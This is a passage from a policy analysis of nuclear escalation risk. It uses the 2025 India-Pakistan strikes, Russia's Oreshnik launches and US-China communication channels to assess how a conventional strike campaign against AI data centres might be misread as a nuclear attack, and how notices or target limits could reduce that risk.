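On May 7, 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as militant camps. The Indian government called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had hit no Pakistani military facilities. By India's account, its director of military operations tried to tell his Pakistani counterpart the same thing after the strikes began, and Pakistan replied that a severe response was inevitable. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft in the opening battle.

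India soon changed targets, attacking air defense radars on May 8 and a series of Pakistani air bases, eleven by its own count, before dawn on May 10. One of the bases, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, houses transport and tanker aircraft and is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. A missile aimed at that headquarters could have followed almost the same path until the last few seconds.

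According to Pakistani officials, India hit Nur Khan with the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. India describes it as conventional, but foreign analysts disagree about whether it could carry a nuclear warhead. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said two months later that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile was nuclear. The BrahMos flies at just under 1 km per second, so his figure implies that Pakistan detected the missile when it was roughly 30 to 40 km away. Sanaullah had a political motive to make India look reckless, but detection at that range is plausible for a low-flying cruise missile.

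Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, later said the army chief had telephoned him at about 2:30 a.m. to report that Indian ballistic missiles had hit Nur Khan and other places. The military's spokesman instead said the missiles were fired from aircraft. A report of ballistic missiles landing beside the nuclear headquarters sounds more like a decapitation attack than like the strike India actually carried out. But the missiles had already landed without a nuclear explosion, so the error could do little harm.

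Pakistan replied with conventional missiles, rockets and drones against Indian bases. That morning its military announced that Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defense minister then said that no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

Days after the ceasefire, the Indian army posted and then removed a video that seemed to show Pakistan firing a Shaheen, a ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Pakistan's foreign ministry denied using one. If some Indian officers believed Pakistan had fired a Shaheen, they did not treat it as a nuclear attack.

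Trump said that the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict. But Perkovich (2026) reports in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* that Indian and Pakistani analysts concluded that neither side made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. This is consistent with Sanaullah, who argued only that Pakistan could have misread the missile.

Experience may have helped Pakistan. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos missile, and Pakistan's air force tracked it until it crashed and did not fire back. The two countries also agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and Perkovich says they have updated the agreement every year and upheld it. Because it covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material, it gave Pakistan some reason to expect restraint, but it doesn't clearly protect a headquarters.

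### Russia's Oreshnik launches

On November 21, 2024, Russia fired an Oreshnik from the Kapustin Yar test range at an aerospace plant in Dnipro, about 800 km away. Ukrainian authorities said that the missile released six warheads, each with six smaller projectiles, and that none contained explosives.

On the day of the launch, a Pentagon spokeswoman said Russia had notified the United States "briefly before the launch through nuclear risk reduction channels". She would not say whether the notice came days, hours or minutes ahead. These channels connect offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange messages about missiles and arms treaties.

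Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov says in TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch* that Russia sent an automated warning 30 minutes before the launch. Podvig (2025), in *Oreshnik in Belarus*, calls this almost certainly an error, because such notices are not automatic. He thinks Russia sent the notice about 24 hours ahead, and notes that rumors of an ICBM launch were circulating in Ukraine the day before. American officials in Kyiv also warned of a major air attack ahead of the strike, according to Meduza's *Russia hits gas field near Lviv in suspected Oreshnik ballistic missile strike* (2026). This evidence favors Podvig's estimate, although a full day's notice does not fit the word "briefly" well.

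Russia probably had no legal duty to give notice of the launch. The 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, covers ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and the Oreshnik has a shorter range than an ICBM. But the Pentagon says Russia based the missile on the RS-26, which other reports describe as a version of the Yars ICBM. Podvig therefore expects the Oreshnik and the Yars to look very similar to satellites while their motors burn. Without the notice, American officers might have seen what looked like an ICBM leaving a Russian test range during a war.

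The United States did not react as though it might be under attack. The same Pentagon spokeswoman said that Washington had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture and had not changed its own. This shows that a nuclear-capable missile need not alarm an observing country that has had advance notice, but it is little evidence of how a country without notice would react.

Russia fired the Oreshnik twice more, each time as part of a much larger attack. In January 2026 it fired one at the Lviv region, near Poland, along with 13 other ballistic missiles, 22 cruise missiles and 242 drones (TWZ, *Russia’s Oreshnik Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine*, 2026). In May it fired one at Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, during an attack that involved 690 weapons, 90 of them missiles, according to Chomsky's *Russia confirms Oreshnik use in massive missile and drone attack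 on Ukraine* (2026). OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, describes reports of a second Oreshnik that night as part of an information war. The French and German leaders called the May launch an escalation, according to DW, but treated it as a conventional attack.

The evidence that Russia gave notice is weaker for these two launches. Before the January attack, the American embassy warned that a significant strike could come within days, and Podvig inferred that Russia had notified Washington. The day before the May launch, Zelensky said that American and European partners had passed on intelligence about preparations for an Oreshnik strike, according to Ukrinform's *Reports of possible “Oreshnik” missile strike in Bila Tserkva area*. That intelligence could have come from a Russian notice, satellites or both.

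No launch seems to have followed a fourth warning. In June 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, cited Ukrainian media reports that Russia had told Washington of a possible launch between June 11 and 14, and that Washington had told Kyiv. A notice under the 1988 agreement remains valid for the same length of time, four days. In September, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026) still reported only three uses. If the reports of the warning were accurate, Russia was following the agreement's format even where the agreement did not apply, and it did not always launch a missile after giving notice.

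### How much the three cases prove

| | Drone raid on Russia | Strike on Nur Khan | First Oreshnik launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weapons | 117 small drones | A few at Nur Khan, more at other bases | One Oreshnik, with a few other missiles |
| Visibility at launch | None to early-warning sensors | Poor, since cruise missiles fly low | Good, since satellites can see the booster |
| Existing war | For more than three years | For three days | For nearly three years |
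| Attacker's ability to disarm the nuclear-armed observer | None | Low with conventional missiles | None with one missile |
| Time for a decision | None before impact, then days | 30 to 45 seconds, by one official's account | Probably a day's notice, then about 15 minutes of flight |

These cases suggest that leaders do not readily mistake conventional attacks for nuclear ones. Russia lost nuclear-capable bombers, missiles landed near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters, and the United States watched Russia fire a missile derived from an ICBM. All three governments correctly judged the weapons to be conventional, or at least acted as if they had. Acton found that leaders tend to assume the worst when analysts cannot identify a weapon, but Pakistan did not act on that assumption when it had less than a minute to judge.

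Three cases are too few to show that governments rarely misread such attacks, though. If they misread each attack independently with probability *r*, the chance of no mistakes in three is (1 − *r*)³, which is still 5 percent when *r* is 63 percent. A campaign against compute would also differ from these cases in ways that matter more than the small sample.

One difference is size, since none of the three involved hundreds of fast missiles aimed at a nuclear power's territory. Iran came closer on October 1, 2024, when it fired roughly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, which almost all analysts believe has nuclear weapons. Israel had no reason to mistake the salvo for a nuclear one, and did not, because Iran had no nuclear warheads. The attack is good evidence that a large salvo alone doesn't cause a misreading, but it doesn't show how a government would read one from the United States or China,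 whose missiles and aircraft may carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

Russia and Pakistan also had less reason to fear a disarming strike because their attackers were too weak to carry one out. Ukraine could destroy bombers but not Russia's silos or its submarines at sea. India has nuclear weapons, but a few cruise missiles could not have disarmed Pakistan, which has around 170 warheads and many mobile launchers. Chinese leaders facing an American campaign could not dismiss the possibility of a disarming strike so easily, because American planners have studied how to destroy China's arsenal and the United States has many of the weapons needed.

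Each attack could be explained as part of an ongoing war. To illustrate with invented numbers, a missile near a nuclear headquarters might be ten times as likely in a disarming strike as in an ordinary raid. In a war where ordinary raids are a thousand times as likely as disarming strikes, seeing that missile raises the probability of a disarming strike to only about 1 percent. In a crisis over AI where the probability starts at 20 percent, the same evidence raises it to 71 percent. A strike campaign against compute would therefore be easier to recognize as conventional if it began during a long conventional war than if it began in peacetime, though the victim might then confuse it with the rest of the war.

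### Giving notice

Russia's handling of the Oreshnik suggests one way an attacker on data centers might make its intentions clear. The 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area, but not of what the missile carries. An attacker could add a list of target sites and a statement that every warhead is conventional. Open Nuclear Network's *The Return of the IRBM* reports that Russia has said it will alert civilians before future Oreshnik strikes. An attacker could likewise issue a public warning telling data center staff to leave.

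But Russia warned a country it was not attacking, whereas an attacker on data centers would be warning its victim, which could use the time to remove chips. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg, so the servers holding 100,000 chips weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or roughly 80 truckloads. If two technicians need 20 minutes to remove a server, which is a guess, 350 people working around the clock could strip a site of that size in a day. The largest sites have about ten times as many chips and would probably lose most of them even with a warning. An attacker could limit how many chips are removed by naming regions instead of buildings, but then the victim would have less information to compare with its radar tracks.

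An attacker planning a disarming strike would lose far more by giving a day's notice, because such a strike depends on surprise. Early notice is therefore much better evidence than the telephone call in the opening scene, which comes after launch, when a lying attacker would lose almost nothing by calling.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 percent of attackers on data centers would give a day's notice, but only 5 percent of attackers planning a disarming strike would. Suppose also that 50 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would telephone after launch. If a large salvo has brought the probability of a disarming strike to 60 percent, a day's notice would lower it to 13 percent, while a call after launch would lower it only to 55 percent.

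The victim might still suspect a trick, in which its officers are led to expect conventional missiles so that they may hesitate when nuclear ones arrive instead. Perkovich gives an example from 1969, when Soviet and Chinese leaders met at Beijing airport after months of border fighting. According to a leading Chinese scholar, Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet peace gesture was a "smoke shell" to hide preparations for a sudden invasion. The victim of a compute campaign might also interpret a conciliatory message in light of what it already feared.

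A sensible victim would disperse its nuclear forces whether or not it believed the notice. Dispersal would protect it against deception and remove much of the pressure to launch on warning. But dispersal also looks like preparation for nuclear use, as Acton, Li and Zhao warned. An attacker that gives notice therefore has to expect its rival's missiles to leave their garrisons, and not conclude that they are about to be fired. It might tell the victim in advance that it expects dispersal and will not attack the dispersed forces, though the victim could not verify this promise.

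### The channels between Washington and Beijing

Washington and Moscow can exchange such messages through a routine they have followed for decades. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that both countries still gave at least 24 hours' notice of planned ICBM and submarine missile launches, according to TASS. The Federation of American Scientists says Russia promised to continue these notices after suspending its participation in New START. Because duty officers receive several notices a year, they know what a normal one looks like.

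Under an agreement that China and Russia signed in 2009 and extended in 2020, each notifies the other when it launches a ballistic missile with a range over 2,000 km in the other's direction. China and the United States have no such arrangement. A Chinese missile fired at the American interior might cross Russian territory, so China could have an established procedure for warning Russia of the launch but none for warning the United States.

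China has occasionally given notice of missile launches anyway. The Federation of American Scientists reports that it told the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the Japanese coast guard 24 hours before one ICBM launch. But the Washington Examiner's *US and allies demand 24-hour notice for ballistic missile launches* reports that the United States criticized China for not alerting others to an ICBM launch, and that a joint statement asked all countries to give a day's notice. Because China gives notice of some launches and not others, an officer can infer less from the absence of notice.

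The United States and China agreed on a direct line between their leaders in 1998 and on one between their defense ministries in 2008, but China has not always been willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

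Contacts improved somewhat afterwards. In November 2025 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the American and Chinese militaries planned to set up channels "to deconflict and deescalate" (Pritchett, 2025, *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit*). Before a summit in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) raised the idea of a hotline for AI and noted that Xi and Biden had agreed in 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. An AI hotline might at least connect officials who understand why a rival would attack a data center, but they would still need a quick way to reach the officers watching the missiles.

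Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) argues that launch notices are worth pursuing even while broader arms control is stuck, because more countries are testing missiles and launching satellites, and someone could mistake a launch for part of a preemptive attack. A pact between Washington and Beijing modeled on the 1988 agreement would help prevent that mistake. In a strike campaign against compute, it would apply mainly to a Chinese attack with ICBMs. It would not cover bombers or cruise missiles, which an American campaign would likely rely on most, unless the two sides added them.

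### Starting small, choosing weapons and sparing bases

An attacker could begin with two or three data centers and then wait, so that the victim could see what had been hit. Striking three sites with three aim points each would take about ten weapons if nine in ten arrived. The attacker would give up most of the delay that a larger campaign could cause. If the three sites held 10 percent of the country's compute, then by the earlier formula the victim would lose about six weeks of hardware growth, and a year later the loss would have shrunk to about two weeks. While the attacker waited, the victim could also disperse and defend its remaining chips.

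The May 2025 fighting shows why a state under attack might not trust that a small attack will stay small. On May 7, India struck nine places it called militant camps and said it was not targeting Pakistan's military. Three days later it was hitting air bases, including the one near the nuclear headquarters. India may well have been sincere at first, since it attributes the change to Pakistan's retaliation. A state that bombs a few data centers would probably face retaliation too, and could expand its targets in the same way.

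Using only weapons that have no nuclear version would remove much of the uncertainty about whether the warheads are nuclear, but each side would lose some of its best options. The United States could not use its stealth bombers, and China could not use refitted ICBMs or, perhaps, the DF-27.

The drone raid shows the limit of this measure. Nobody could have mistaken a small drone for a nuclear weapon, yet drones destroyed nuclear-capable bombers. In *Strategic Stability and the Ukraine War*, Hoffmann (2024) argues that conventional missiles and gliders may now threaten silos and mobile launchers as well. An attacker planning a disarming strike with such weapons could also truthfully call them conventional.

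Sparing nuclear bases is probably the measure that would limit an American attacker least, because China's inland data centers are mostly far from its silo fields. It would limit China more. If 2 percent of data centers lie close to a nuclear base, as assumed earlier, a rule against hitting those data centers would remove less than one site on average from a 40-site campaign. But that average doesn't reflect the importance of northern Virginia, which China would have to avoid striking to stay clear of the Pentagon.

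The attacker also has to know what the victim counts as nuclear. India might see Nur Khan as an air base for transport and tanker planes, while a Pakistani officer might think first of the headquarters next door. After the fighting, rumors spread that India had also hit the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is thought to have a nuclear site. An Indian air marshal denied it and added, perhaps ironically, that India had not known about any nuclear installation there. China and the United States both keep some nuclear facilities secret, so an attacker could try to spare every nuclear site and still hit a cable or bunker that the victim regarded as part of its deterrent.
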